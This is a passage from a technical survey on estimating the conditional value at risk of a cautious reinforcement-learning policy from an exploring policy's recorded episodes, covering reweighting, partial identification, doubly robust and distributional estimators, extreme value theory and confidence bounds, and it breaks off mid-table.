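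*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid the exponential growth of episode weights when the state contains everything relevant to the future. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses the same idea for tasks without a fixed end and notes that rarely visited pairs can still have large weights.

The formula doesn't apply directly to CVaR because CVaR depends on how rewards combine within an episode. Suppose an episode has two steps, and each step has a 1% chance of a loss of 50. In one environment, a loss at the first step always leads to another at the second, so 1% of episodes return −100. In the other, the two losses never occur together, so 2% of episodes return −50. Both environments have the same visit frequencies and a mean return of −1, but their CVaRs over the worst 1% are −100 and −50.

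One solution is to add the reward accumulated so far to the state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes this construction, which Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011 to find policies with a good CVaR. With this addition, an episode's final state contains its return, and visit weights on the final states give the return distribution.

Including accumulated reward in the state makes the coverage requirement stricter, because the explorer must have reached the same state with the same accumulated reward. Suppose that in the ten-step task, each departure from the careful policy's action earns one extra point and does not affect the next state. Without accumulated reward in the state, the ratio is 2 at every step. With accumulated reward included, the ratio for the last action is 1,024, because the careful policy always arrives at the last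 step with no extra points, while the explorer does so in only one of 512 episodes. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which the state includes the full history and the ratio becomes "an exponential object". Accumulated reward is usually a much shorter summary than the full history, so the loss of coverage may be smaller.

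A model of the environment's transitions doesn't need to track accumulated reward. It can work backward from the end of the episode, using the recursion that Huang and colleagues derive for the return distribution. Without discounting, it is

$$F_{s,a}(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[F_{s'}(t-r)\big]$$

where F_{s,a} is the distribution of rewards still to come after action a in state s, r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. Earlier rewards are irrelevant at this stage, because they only shift the final total. In the example with two losses, the transitions show whether the first loss leads to the second, which is the information missing from the visit frequencies.

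Wu and colleagues fit these distributions one step at a time, starting with the last. They prove that the total error is at most √C times the sum of the fitting errors at each step, where their C is never larger than the maximum visit ratio. For the two routes, √C is at most √20, or about 4.5. Hong, Qi and Wong (2024), in *Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization*, instead choose distributions that make the two sides of the recursion agree as closely as possible. Unlike Wu and colleagues' guarantee, theirs doesn't require that the model can represent every intermediate distribution in the backward calculation.

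In 2022, Huang and colleagues named extending visit-frequency weights to return distributions as future work, and no published method seems to have done it directly. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) trains a model to predict an episode's weight from its first state and its return. In long tasks, nearly all the training weights are zero and a few are enormous, so most models learn to output zero. The closest later work is probably *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), which weights states and short segments of episodes to calibrate a learned return model. It produces an interval that should contain a new episode's return with a chosen probability, but it doesn't estimate CVaR.

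### A range instead of a number

When support is missing, the data are compatible with a range of answers, and calculating that range is called partial identification. Suppose the careful policy takes the ferry in 0.5% of episodes and the long route in the rest, while the explorer never takes the ferry. All returns lie between −100 and 10.

Let u be the probability that an episode of the careful policy includes an unsupported choice, here 0.005. The CVaR is lowest if all these episodes have the worst possible return, m, and highest if they have the best. Let A(p) be the sum of the lowest returns among the supported episodes, each multiplied by its probability, until the probabilities add up to p. If u is at most α and the supported episodes have a total probability of at least α, then

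$$\frac{u\,m + A(\alpha-u)}{\alpha}\;\le\;\text{CVaR}_\alpha\;\le\;\frac{A(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

If u exceeds α, the lower limit is simply m.

In the example, long-route disasters make up 0.995 × 0.002 = 0.00199 of the careful policy's episodes. If every ferry trip returns −100, the worst 1% consists of 0.00699 of all episodes at −100 and 0.00301 at 8, for a CVaR of −67.5. If every ferry trip returns 10, the worst 1% contains only long-route episodes, and the CVaR is −13.5.

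| Share of episodes on the ferry | Possible mean return | Possible CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.68 to 7.79 | −24.4 to −13.6 |
| 0.5% | 7.25 to 7.80 | −67.5 to −13.5 |
| 1% | 6.71 to 7.81 | −100 to −13.4 |
| 5% | 2.39 to 7.89 | −100 to −12.5 |

These ranges assume perfect knowledge of the long route, so more episodes from the same explorer can't narrow them. With a real record, sampling error makes them wider. The lower limit depends heavily on the assumed worst return. If a ferry trip could return −1,000, the limit in the second row would be −517.5, and without any known floor there would be no lower limit.

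Reweighting gives a single value in this range, which depends on how the method implicitly treats the ferry trips. With plain weights and unlimited data, estimating F directly leaves these trips out of the tail and gives a CVaR of −13.5, the most optimistic answer. Estimating 1 − F places them at the worst possible return and gives −67.5. Self-normalising the weights treats the ferry as if it were like the long route and gives −13.6.

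A single gap of this kind means that no weight exists for episodes that cross it. The other 99.5% of the careful policy's episodes still overlap with the explorer's, which is why the range can be informative. Chen and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that one such gap makes the two policies' episode distributions mutually singular, meaning that they don't overlap at all. They show only that the episodes crossing the gap have no weight. They list partial identification for whole trajectories as an open problem. The range above is a simple form of partial identification that uses none of the task's structure. In longer tasks, an analyst could narrow it by using the rewards that come before the first unsupported choice.

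The analyst can calculate u from the two policies for a single decision, but in longer tasks u depends on which states the careful policy reaches. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves for single decisions that the expected average weight is 1 − u, and the same holds for episode weights. The analyst can therefore estimate u easily from the average weight, but not precisely enough for a small tail. In a ferry record of 10,000 episodes, the average weight has a standard deviation of about 0.043, nearly nine times the 0.005 the analyst is trying to detect. Under the paper's conservative confidence formula, measuring u to within 0.005 would take about 30 million episodes if the explorer's rarest action had a probability of 5%.

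### Smoothness and the cliff edge

An assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes can narrow the range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, consider single decisions and assume that the mean outcome μ of an action changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. If x is a situation where the explorer never took the action, then

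$$\mu(x)\;\ge\;\max_{j}\big[\mu(x_j) - L\,\text{dist}(x,x_j)\big]$$

where each x_j is a situation where it could have. The upper limit follows in the same way, with a minimum and a plus sign. A larger L is a weaker assumption, and as L grows the range widens to the one set by the best and worst possible outcomes.

They tested this on an hour of data from Yahoo's front page, where the site had shown users articles at random. They discarded some visits to imitate an explorer that never showed certain articles to certain users, then evaluated policies that would show those articles to those users. Support was missing for 4.3% to 16.8% of the data points, depending on the policy. With L = 1, the ranges for the click rate were 91.5% to 73.5% narrower than with no smoothness assumption. Estimates based only on a fitted model's predictions were too high.

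L is hard to choose because the data can show that a value is too small but not that it is large enough. In a second test, on a classification dataset with 10,000 samples per run, a range based on L = 2 contained the true value (to within 0.01) in only 9.5% of runs, mostly because the fitted outcomes varied more quickly than L = 2 allows even where the explorer had support. With L = 3, the range contained it in 96.9% of runs. Khan and colleagues caution that outcomes may be much less smooth where support is missing.

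A cliff edge is such a place. The analyst can apply the method to a tail by using the chance of disaster as the mean outcome. Suppose an explorer drives along a cliff road, always at least one metre from the edge, and its chance of going over is 0.05% at two metres and 0.1% at one metre. The careful policy moves to within half a metre of the edge in 1% of episodes, to make room for oncoming trucks, and returns 8 in all others. If L is set to the observed slope of 0.05 percentage points per metre, the method gives a chance of going over at half a metre of at most 0.125%, and a CVaR of at least 7.9. But if the ground there is crumbling and half of these episodes end in disaster, the CVaR is −46. Allowing for that would require an L about 2,000 times the observed slope.

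Khan and colleagues also consider assumptions about direction, such as that driving closer to the edge is never safer. This assumption would imply a chance of at least 0.1% at half a metre, but it would not set an upper limit, which is what matters for safety.

### Three responses to missing support

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to learn a policy from data with missing support. The first restricts the actions by setting the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescaling the rest. Without the ferry, for example, the careful policy would always take the long route, and its CVaR would again be −13.6. This method requires calculating the explorer's probabilities for every decision after deployment. The second extrapolates rewards to the unsupported actions, using either the worst possible reward or a learned model's prediction. The third considers only policies that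 give unsupported actions a total probability of at most κ.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested these methods on image classification and credit-card fraud data, each turned into single decisions. Ordinary weighting got worse as more actions lost support. It effectively assumes a reward of zero for unsupported actions, so it did especially badly when they shifted the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], which made zero the best possible reward. Restricting the actions also performed poorly, probably because it often removed the best ones. Restricting the policies did well throughout. A doubly robust method, which combines a learned model with weighted data, also did well, but it got worse when the model had too few input features. They recommend restricting the policies, particularly when the model may be wrong.

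Their tests measured average performance, and a limit that is harmless for the average can be far too loose for a tail. With κ = 1%, the mean can be off by at most 1% of the range of returns, but the table above shows that the CVaR over the worst 1% could still be −100. Even with κ = 0.1%, the CVaR could be anywhere from −24.4 to −13.6. An analyst estimating the tail therefore needs a κ far below α. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises reporting intervals when coverage is poor and waiting for more data before deploying the policy.

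The actions a risk-seeking explorer never takes may be the careful ones. If it never takes the long route, restricting the actions leaves only the short route, with a CVaR of −100. Assuming the worst possible reward gives the long route a CVaR of −100 as well, and restricting the policies rules out any that often take it. The long route's true CVaR is −13.6, but none of these responses would show that it is safer. Finding that out would require either trips on the long route or a model that can infer its dangers from the episodes the explorer recorded.

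## Filling the gaps with a learned model

An analyst can use the explorer's episodes to learn a model of how the environment responds to each action, then calculate what would happen if the risk-averse policy chose the actions. This uses many episodes that reweighting whole episodes would discard, but it introduces the model's own errors, which can be hard to detect in the tail.

### Working backward from the last step

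The calculation uses the earlier recursion for F_{s,a}, the distribution of the rewards still to come after action a in state s. Averaging F_{s,a} over the careful policy's actions gives F_s, the distribution from state s:

$$F_s(t)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,F_{s,a}(t),\qquad F_{s,a}(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[F_{s'}(t-r)\mid s,a\big]$$

For example, if an action gives a reward of −2, the total is −100 or less exactly when the later rewards add up to −98 or less. After the last step, no rewards remain, so F_s(t) is 1 for t ≥ 0 and 0 for t < 0. Working back from there to the first step gives the return distribution of the whole episode. The recursion dates from 1982, and Huang and colleagues extended it to random rewards.

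The analyst can estimate the probabilities of the next reward r and next state s′ by counting what followed each action in the explorer's record. The explorer's preferences determine how often an action appears, but not what follows it. The careful policy enters the calculation only through π(a | s), its probability of choosing action a in state s.

This method joins steps from different episodes, so it doesn't need one episode that follows the careful policy from start to finish. Take the ten-step task in which the explorer matches the careful policy's action half the time and actions don't affect the next state. Suppose an episode normally returns 8, but each of the careful policy's actions has a 0.02% chance of a mishap that subtracts 108 points. Over ten steps, the chance of a mishap is about 0.2%, as on the long route.

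Reweighting can use only the ten or so matching episodes in a record of 10,000, but about 5,000 episodes contain the careful action at any given step. The model uses all of these to estimate the risk of that step, so its estimate of the 0.2% has a standard error of about 0.0006, compared with 0.014 for reweighting. This is as precise as an estimate from 5,000 of the careful policy's own episodes.

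Joining episodes this way is valid only if the state contains everything from the past that affects the future. In the earlier two-step example, a loss of 50 at the first step always led to another at the second. If the recorded state doesn't show whether the first loss occurred, the model treats the two losses as independent. It still gives the correct mean of −1, but its CVaR over the worst 1% is −50.5 instead of −100. More data would not correct this error. Reweighting avoids it because it keeps each episode whole.

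### Correcting the model with weighted data

Huang and colleagues combine the two approaches in a doubly robust estimator of the return distribution. Write F̄ for the model's probabilities. For a single decision, the model's estimate is F̄_s(t), the average of F̄_{s,a}(t) over the careful policy's actions. Each recorded episode shows how far off the model was for one action, and the importance weight w corrects for how often the explorer chose it:

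$$\hat F(t)=\bar F_s(t)+w\big(\mathbf{1}\{R\le t\}-\bar F_{s,a}(t)\big)$$

The final estimate averages this over all episodes. In longer tasks, the estimate for the next state replaces the indicator,

$$\hat F_{s_h}(t)=\bar F_{s_h}(t)+w_h\big(\hat F_{s_{h+1}}(t-r_h)-\bar F_{s_h,a_h}(t)\big)$$

where w_h is the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities at step h alone. Substituting each step into the one before gives

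$$\hat F(t)=\bar F_{s_1}(t)+\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_1\cdots w_h\Big(\bar F_{s_{h+1}}(t-z_h)-\bar F_{s_h,a_h}(t-z_{h-1})\Big)$$

where z_h is the total reward up to and including step h. The bracket is the change in the predicted chance of a bad total once the outcome of step h is known. The weights still multiply, but with a good model most of the brackets are small.

If the weights are correct, the estimator is unbiased even when the model is badly wrong, because averaging w_h F̄_{s_h,a_h} over the explorer's actions gives exactly F̄_{s_h}, and the model's contributions cancel. If the model is correct but the weights are wrong, the bracketed terms average to zero and the estimator is still unbiased. Statisticians therefore call it doubly robust.

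Suppose a model puts the long route's chance of disaster at 1% when the true chance is 0.2%. If 10,000 episodes include 500 long-route trips and one disaster, the corrected estimate is 0.01 + 0.002 × (1 − 500 × 0.01) = 0.002, which is correct. With no disaster, the estimate is 0. Each recorded disaster adds 0.002, as it did without the model.

The estimate F̂ may not be a valid distribution. With 522 trips and no disaster, for instance, the estimated chance of disaster is slightly negative. Huang and colleagues replace each value of F̂ with the largest value at that t or any lower one, then limit it to between 0 and 1. In the lower tail, this can only raise the estimated probability of bad returns and so lower the estimated CVaR. Their error guarantee for the adjusted estimate grows with the largest one-step ratio raised to the power H, because it allows for the worst possible model. With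 a ratio of 2 and 200 steps, that factor is about 10⁶⁰.

### The noise that remains

A weighted estimate is noisy partly because the explorer's actions vary and partly because the environment's responses do. The variance formula that Huang and colleagues derive shows that the doubly robust estimator reduces only the noise from the actions. With a perfect model, this noise disappears. For a single decision in one starting state, the remaining variance is

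$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[w^2\,F_{s,a}(t)\big(1-F_{s,a}(t)\big)\Big]$$

For the long route's chance of disaster, this variance is 20 × 0.002 × 0.998/10,000, which gives a standard error of about 0.002. That is as large as the probability being estimated and almost the same as the standard error from plain reweighting. The explorer's choice of route accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance in this case, and the rest comes from whether a disaster occurs.

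The model helps far more in the middle of the distribution. Both of the long route's possible returns are at most 8, so the chance of a return of at most 8 is 1. Plain reweighting estimates this chance with a standard error of 0.044, which a perfect model reduces to zero. Unlike plain reweighting, the doubly robust estimator also gives the same answer whether the analyst estimates F or 1 − F.

Huang and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than theirs when the model is perfect. The last step of the proof assumes that the state and the rewards so far determine the whole history. This assumption holds trivially for the two routes but fails for the ten-step task, where every sequence of actions leads to the same states.

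| Estimate of the 0.2% chance in the ten-step task | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Reweighting whole episodes | 0.014 |
| Doubly robust, with a perfect model | 0.006 |
| Model fitted to the same record, no correction | 0.0006 |

The doubly robust estimate is about ten times as noisy as the uncorrected one because it multiplies the outcome of the last step by up to 1,024. The correction protects against a wrong model, so an analyst who doesn't trust the recorded state to be complete has to accept this noise. Otherwise, the uncorrected estimate is the better choice here.

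Adding assumptions can reduce the error further. In the earlier bridge example, the careful policy crosses only when the road is closed, in 0.1% of episodes, while the explorer crosses half the time regardless. Reweighting can use only the five or so crossings in 10,000 episodes when the road was closed, so its estimate of the chance of disaster has a relative error of about 140%. A model that assumes the bridge is always equally dangerous can use all 5,000 crossings, including the 500 that ended in disaster. Its relative error is about 32%, nearly all of it from estimating how often the road closes.

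But if the storms that close the road also make the bridge slippery, this estimate is too low, and five crossings are too few to reveal the mistake. A route the explorer never took presents a similar problem. The 475 disasters on the short route are informative about the long one if brake failure causes the disasters on both, but we can't tell from the record whether it does.

### The cliff and the insulin pump

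Huang and colleagues tested their estimators on Cliffwalk, the grid beside a cliff described earlier, and on a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps. In the simulator, the agent chose among six insulin doses. It gained a point when blood sugar was in the healthy range and lost one when it was too high or two when it was too low. The explorer mixed the policy being evaluated with random actions in various proportions.

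They fitted the model to half of the episodes, corrected it with the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two results. For Cliffwalk, they deliberately made the model slightly wrong by setting its time limit to 201 steps. The diabetes model grouped continuous blood sugar readings into ranges, which also introduced error.

In both tasks, the doubly robust estimator and a version with self-normalised weights were more accurate than every form of reweighting for the whole distribution, the mean, and the averages of the worst and best 25% of episodes. The uncorrected model sometimes did better than either when there was very little recorded data. It also estimated the best outcomes in Cliffwalk well, but it was poor at estimating the worst ones, which are the ones that matter for safety.

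These results are good evidence for combining a model with weights in long tasks. They are weaker evidence about rare disasters, because the tail included a quarter of all episodes, and about risk-seeking explorers, because this explorer's extra actions were random.

### Learning return distributions without weights

Counting outcomes works when there are few states. When states are images or medical readings, researchers instead train a flexible model, usually a neural network, to predict the return distribution directly. For each recorded transition, Wu and colleagues' backward method samples an action from the careful policy at the next state. It then samples a future return from the distribution already fitted for that state and action, and adds the recorded reward. The model for the previous step is trained on these totals. The method never uses the explorer's action probabilities, so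 the data doesn't need to include them. Missing information, such as fog that influenced the driver, would still bias the result.

The choice of model can matter a great deal. In the 20-step test, a mixture of Gaussians did best, with an error of about 4%. A diffusion model misplaced 29% of the probability, and an older quantile-based method misplaced 60%. The true returns also followed a mixture of Gaussians, which gave the best method an advantage that an analyst can't count on.

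The measure of fit is just as important. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out which measures are suitable. Each transition shows only one of the possible next states, but the model has to learn the average distribution over all of them, so the measure's expected value must be lowest at that average.

Some natural training losses are not minimised by the true distribution of returns, which is dangerous for tail estimates. Suppose an action leads to a crash, with a return of −100, in 0.2% of cases and to a return of 8 otherwise. The Wasserstein distance is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. A model that minimises its average Wasserstein distance to the individual recorded outcomes predicts 8 every time, because the best prediction at each return threshold follows the majority of outcomes, much as a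 median does. Total variation distance, the share of misplaced probability, has the same defect. Minimising the squared difference between the distribution functions gives the correct 0.2%, and so does maximum likelihood.

Hong and colleagues prove error bounds for a family of suitable measures. With finitely many states and actions, the bounds can cover every state-action pair, but they grow in inverse proportion to how often the rarest pair appears in the data. With larger state spaces, they cover only the average error over the states the risk-averse policy visits.

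They also tested the methods on seven Atari games with up to 10,000 recorded transitions. Their methods beat Wu and colleagues' method and two quantile-based methods in most games, while total variation did badly. In the main test, the policy under evaluation acted at random 30% of the time and the explorer 40%, so no action's probability ratio exceeded 1.17. Data from explorers with worse coverage led to similar conclusions.

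In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network that takes a state, an action and a quantile level, such as 1%, and outputs the return at that level. They draw the level at random for each training example. They prove that the error of the whole estimated distribution can shrink as fast as the best known rate for the mean alone, if coverage is adequate and the network can represent each step of the recursion.

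The guarantee also requires returns to be reasonably dense around every quantile, which is unlikely in a tail. On the long route, no returns lie between −100 and 8. Only 1% of the random quantile levels fall in the worst 1%, so the network is trained little there.

In the pole-balancing task CartPole, Kuang and colleagues compared datasets in which the evaluated policy chose 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the actions and the rest were random. The error fell with more data and rose with the share of random actions. In a one-step task with heavy-tailed rewards, estimating the mean return by averaging 32 quantiles gave a mean squared error of 0.00093, compared with 0.0113 for a network that predicted the mean directly. They attribute the gain partly to a loss function that is less sensitive to extreme returns. This lower sensitivity helps with the mean, but CVaR depends on how extreme those returns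 are.

### Accurate on average, wrong in the tail

These guarantees and tests measure error over the whole distribution. If the Wasserstein error is W, the CVaR can be off by as much as W/α. For example, a model of the long route that always predicts 8 misplaces 0.2% of the probability, a twentieth as much as the best result in the 20-step test. Its Wasserstein error is 0.216 points on a scale from −100 to 8. But its CVaR over the worst 1% is 8 instead of −13.6, an error of 21.6, which equals W/α.

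Wu and colleagues point out that their guarantee extends to CVaR, since a small enough error in the distribution means a small error in the CVaR. The conversion factor is again D/α, or 10,800 for the long route. Keeping the CVaR error within 2 points this way requires misplacing less than 0.02% of the probability. Even with only 100 candidate distributions, their bound would require about 18 billion episodes for 95% confidence. The bound is conservative, but a good overall fit still guarantees little about the worst 1%.

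Methods that train safe policies often simplify the tail further. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, estimate only the mean and variance of an episode's total cost and calculate the CVaR as if the costs followed a Gaussian distribution. They note that WCSAC, the cautious learner from the maze, makes the same assumption. For returns, the formula is

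$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \text{mean}-\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\times\text{standard deviation}$$

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The table applies it to the long route, using the correct mean (7.784) and standard deviation (4.83).

| Tail fraction | True CVaR | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 | −2.2 |
| 1% | −13.6 | −5.1 |
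| 0.1% | −100 | −8.5 |

The formula is too pessimistic for the worst 5% and far too optimistic for the worst 0.1%.

To reuse old data, Kim and Oh weight each recorded action by its own probability ratio instead of multiplying ratios over the episode. They limit the resulting error by keeping each new policy close to the data. In robot simulations and on real robots, their method had the fewest total safety violations of the methods compared. A rough CVaR estimate may well be good enough to guide training, but that doesn't make it reliable for evaluating the finished policy.

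### Extending the curve beyond the data

Extreme value theory is a more principled way to estimate a tail from few observations. For a wide class of distributions, the shortfalls below a sufficiently low threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so an analyst can fit one to the moderately bad returns and extrapolate to the extreme ones.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use this to train policies. They choose a threshold, fit the curve to the outcomes beyond it and calculate the CVaR from the fitted curve. In terms of returns, with a threshold u and a share p_u of episodes below it, the formula is

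$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u-\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{(p_u/\alpha)^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right)$$

where σ is the scale of the shortfalls and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. The formula applies for ξ below 1, since with heavier tails the average shortfall is infinite.

Suppose 5% of 2,000 episodes return less than 0, and the fit gives σ = 10 and ξ = 0.2. The worst 0.1% contains only two episodes, but the fit uses 100. The formula gives a CVaR of −87 for that worst 0.1%. If ξ were 0.4, it would be −174. The estimate is very sensitive to the shape of the curve, which the analyst must infer from less extreme returns. A threshold closer to ordinary returns provides more data, but the theory may not hold there.

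In simulations with 2,000 episodes per update, Davar and colleagues minimised the average cost of the worst 0.2%, or four episodes. Their method found the best policy faster than averaging those four costs directly, especially when the tail was heavy. The simulated costs came from the same family of curves that they fitted, so the conditions were ideal for the method. It also did better in a more realistic task, hedging a financial option against the worst 0.1% of losses. The advantage was larger with 1,000 simulated price paths than with 10,000.

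In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extended the method to neural networks and compared it with ordinary CVaR training on another hedging task. On 100,000 new price paths, the two policies had the same average hedging error. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the average loss was 10.0 with the fitted tail and 17.5 without it. They caution that this doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

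Both papers fit the curve to simulated episodes of the policy itself. An analyst using an explorer's data would first have to weight the shortfalls, and might have few left to fit the curve to. The two-route record has an effective size of 500, so its worst 5% would amount to about 25 episodes.

Even with plenty of data, the method assumes that extreme outcomes continue the pattern of moderate ones. Davar and colleagues note that the most extreme outcomes may not have occurred yet. A fitted curve can account for these if they are worse versions of what the data already contain, such as larger market losses, but not if they are a different kind of failure.

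Suppose traffic makes the long route's ordinary returns vary around 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.2% of trips still end in a crash at −100. With 500 trips, there is a 37% chance that the record contains no crash. If it contains none, a curve fitted to the slowest trips describes only traffic delays, and extending it gives a CVaR of about 5 for the worst 1%, while the true value is about −16. The theory behind this extrapolation doesn't apply to the full distribution of returns, because it excludes distributions with a lump of probability at the worst possible value.

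A statistical test of the fit would not reveal the problem, because the curve describes the recorded delays well and would probably pass. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use such a test to decide when to trust the curve, but warn that passing it doesn't prove the tail has the assumed shape.

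## From an estimate to a verdict on safety

From the same data, a plain estimate can make a hardly tested route look safe, while a pessimistic estimate can make a safe route look dangerous. Suppose 10,000 recorded episodes include only 20 trips on the long route, none of which ended in disaster. The table uses the worst 10% of episodes because the short route already has the lowest possible CVaR over the worst 1%.

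| Route | Trips | Disasters | True CVaR | Plain estimate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9,980 | 499 | −45 | −45 | −49 |
| Long | 20 | 0 | 5.8 | 8 | −100 |

The plain estimate happens to rank the routes correctly. But if the long route's chance of disaster were 10%, its true CVaR would be −100, and there would still be a 12% chance of 20 trips without a disaster, in which case the estimate would again be 8.

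The lower bound assumes the highest plausible chance of disaster, which is 13.9% after 20 clean trips. An analyst who ranks routes by this bound chooses the short one, because its danger is well documented and the long route's safety is not. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* describes the same bias for situations in which the explorer never takes a policy's action. Assuming the best about those situations favours policies that depart from the explorer, while assuming the worst favours policies close to it, which take similar risks when the explorer is risk-seeking.

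### A band around the return distribution

Chandak and colleagues calculate a confidence band, a pair of curves that contain the whole return distribution F between them with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose a few returns κ₁ < κ₂ < … < κ_K, called key points.
2. At each key point, F(κ) is the mean of w·**1**{R ≤ κ} over the explorer's episodes. Any confidence interval for the mean of a bounded quantity therefore gives a lower and an upper limit for F(κ).
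3. Divide the permitted failure probability δ among the key points. If the intervals' failure probabilities add up to at most δ, all the intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Fill in the rest using the fact that F never decreases. Between two key points, F is at least the lower limit at the left one and at most the upper limit at the right one.
5. Cut the band off at probabilities of 0 and 1, and at the worst and best possible returns.

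If U_i is the upper limit at κ_i and m is the worst possible return, the upper edge of the band is

$$F_+(t)=\min_{i:\,\kappa_i\ge t}U_i\quad\text{for } t\ge m,\qquad F_+(t)=0\quad\text{for } t<m$$

with a value of 1 above the last key point. The lowest CVaR compatible with the band is the CVaR of F₊. This curve jumps to U₁ at m, so any probability that the data cannot rule out below the first key point goes to the worst possible return. Probability between two key points moves to the lower one.

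The lower bound therefore depends on m, even if no recorded episode had a return close to m. Chandak and colleagues suggest calculating m from the smallest possible reward. For example, if rewards are never below −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, m is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. For small α, an upper bound on the CVaR doesn't require m.

With more key points, the band follows F more closely, but each interval is allowed a smaller failure probability and is therefore wider. Chandak and colleagues use about log n key points. They use 5% of the data to choose the positions and the other 95% to calculate the band, so that the choice doesn't invalidate the guarantee. They normally choose positions that minimize the band's area, but for CVaR they propose maximizing the lower bound on CVaR instead, which makes the band tighter in the lower tail and looser elsewhere.

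The band can also allow for a change in the environment after the data were collected. If the change can shift F by at most ε at any return, the analyst widens the band by ε. Even if the analyst knew the long route's 0.2% chance of disaster exactly, allowing for a shift of half a percentage point would lower the bound on CVaR over the worst 1% from −13.6 to −67.6.

### Five hundred clean trips

Suppose an operator will deploy the careful policy only if its CVaR over the worst 1% of returns is above −20. The long route meets this threshold, with a true CVaR of −13.6, but the operator has only the explorer's data to judge it by.

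No returns fall between −100 and 8, so one key point between them is enough. As calculated earlier, 500 trips without a disaster still allow a disaster probability of up to 0.6% at 95% confidence. At that probability the CVaR would be about −57, so the operator can't approve the policy on this evidence.

A CVaR above −20 requires a chance of disaster below 0.26% per trip. Establishing this takes 1,154 trips if none ends in disaster, and collecting that many takes about 23,000 of the explorer's episodes. The long route meets the requirement, with a 0.2% chance of disaster, but it would still fail this test about 90% of the time, because its chance of completing 1,154 trips without a disaster is only 0.998^1154 ≈ 0.10.

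The operator can allow some disasters in a longer record without weakening the guarantee.

| Disasters allowed | Long-route trips needed | Explorer episodes needed | Chance that the long route passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,154 | 23,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,830 | 37,000 | 12% |
| 5 | 4,060 | 81,000 | 18% |
| 20 | 11,200 | 224,000 | 35% |
| 90 | 41,400 | 830,000 | 80% |

The test needs so many trips because the true chance of disaster, 0.2%, is close to the limit of 0.26%. A much safer route would pass more easily. If its chance of disaster were 0.01%, 89% of records with 1,154 trips would be clean.

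The operator has to fix the number of trips in advance. If the operator instead restarted the count after each disaster and waited for 1,154 clean trips in a row, almost any route would eventually be approved. One with a 0.3% chance of disaster, and so a CVaR of −24.4, would pass after about 10,000 trips on average. Sequential tests let the analyst check the evidence as it arrives. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) treats such a test as a betting game in which the bettor's wealth grows if the new policy is better than the old one. If the new policy is no better, the probability that the paper's rule deploys it is at most δ.

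### General bounds need more data

The calculation above depends on knowing that each trip either returns 8 or ends in disaster. Bounds that work for any return distribution are wider, especially in the tail.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derive a widely used bound for a policy's own episodes. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrite it in a simpler form. With n episodes, the true distribution function exceeds the recorded one by at most ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) at every return, with probability at least 1 − δ. For returns, this implies

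$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,m+\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\,\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}\qquad\text{if }\varepsilon<\alpha$$

The bound gives a weight of ε/α to the worst possible return, m, and the remaining weight to the recorded tail. If ε is at least α, the bound is m.

The recorded long-route trips are episodes of the careful policy, so the formula applies to them directly. For 500 trips, ε is 5.5%, and the bound over the worst 1% is −100 whatever the record contains. The bound rises above −100 only after about 15,000 clean trips. Six clean trips are enough to show that the median return is 8, because that only requires ε to be below one half. With bands of equal width everywhere, a bound over the worst α needs about (0.5/α)² times as many trips as a bound on the median, or 2,500 times as many for the worst 1%. Chandak and colleagues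 likewise found in their simulations that bounds on CVaR and variance needed more data to tighten than bounds on the median.

In terms of returns, Thomas and Learned-Miller's lower bound depends on the worst possible return but not on the best. Their original paper reversed the two, and Thomas (2020) corrects this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. Brown's 2007 bound depends on both and assumes a continuous distribution, but its width grows with 1/√α instead of 1/α. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound was still tighter in most of their tests, and *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* describes it as very sharp in practice, despite its poorer dependence on α.

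*Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) uses an empirical Bernstein bound for data with unequal weights. This bound is tighter when the weighted values vary little. The table shows how much data each method would need to establish a CVaR above −20 if no long-route trip ended in disaster.

| Method | Clean long-route trips | Explorer episodes |
|---|---|---|
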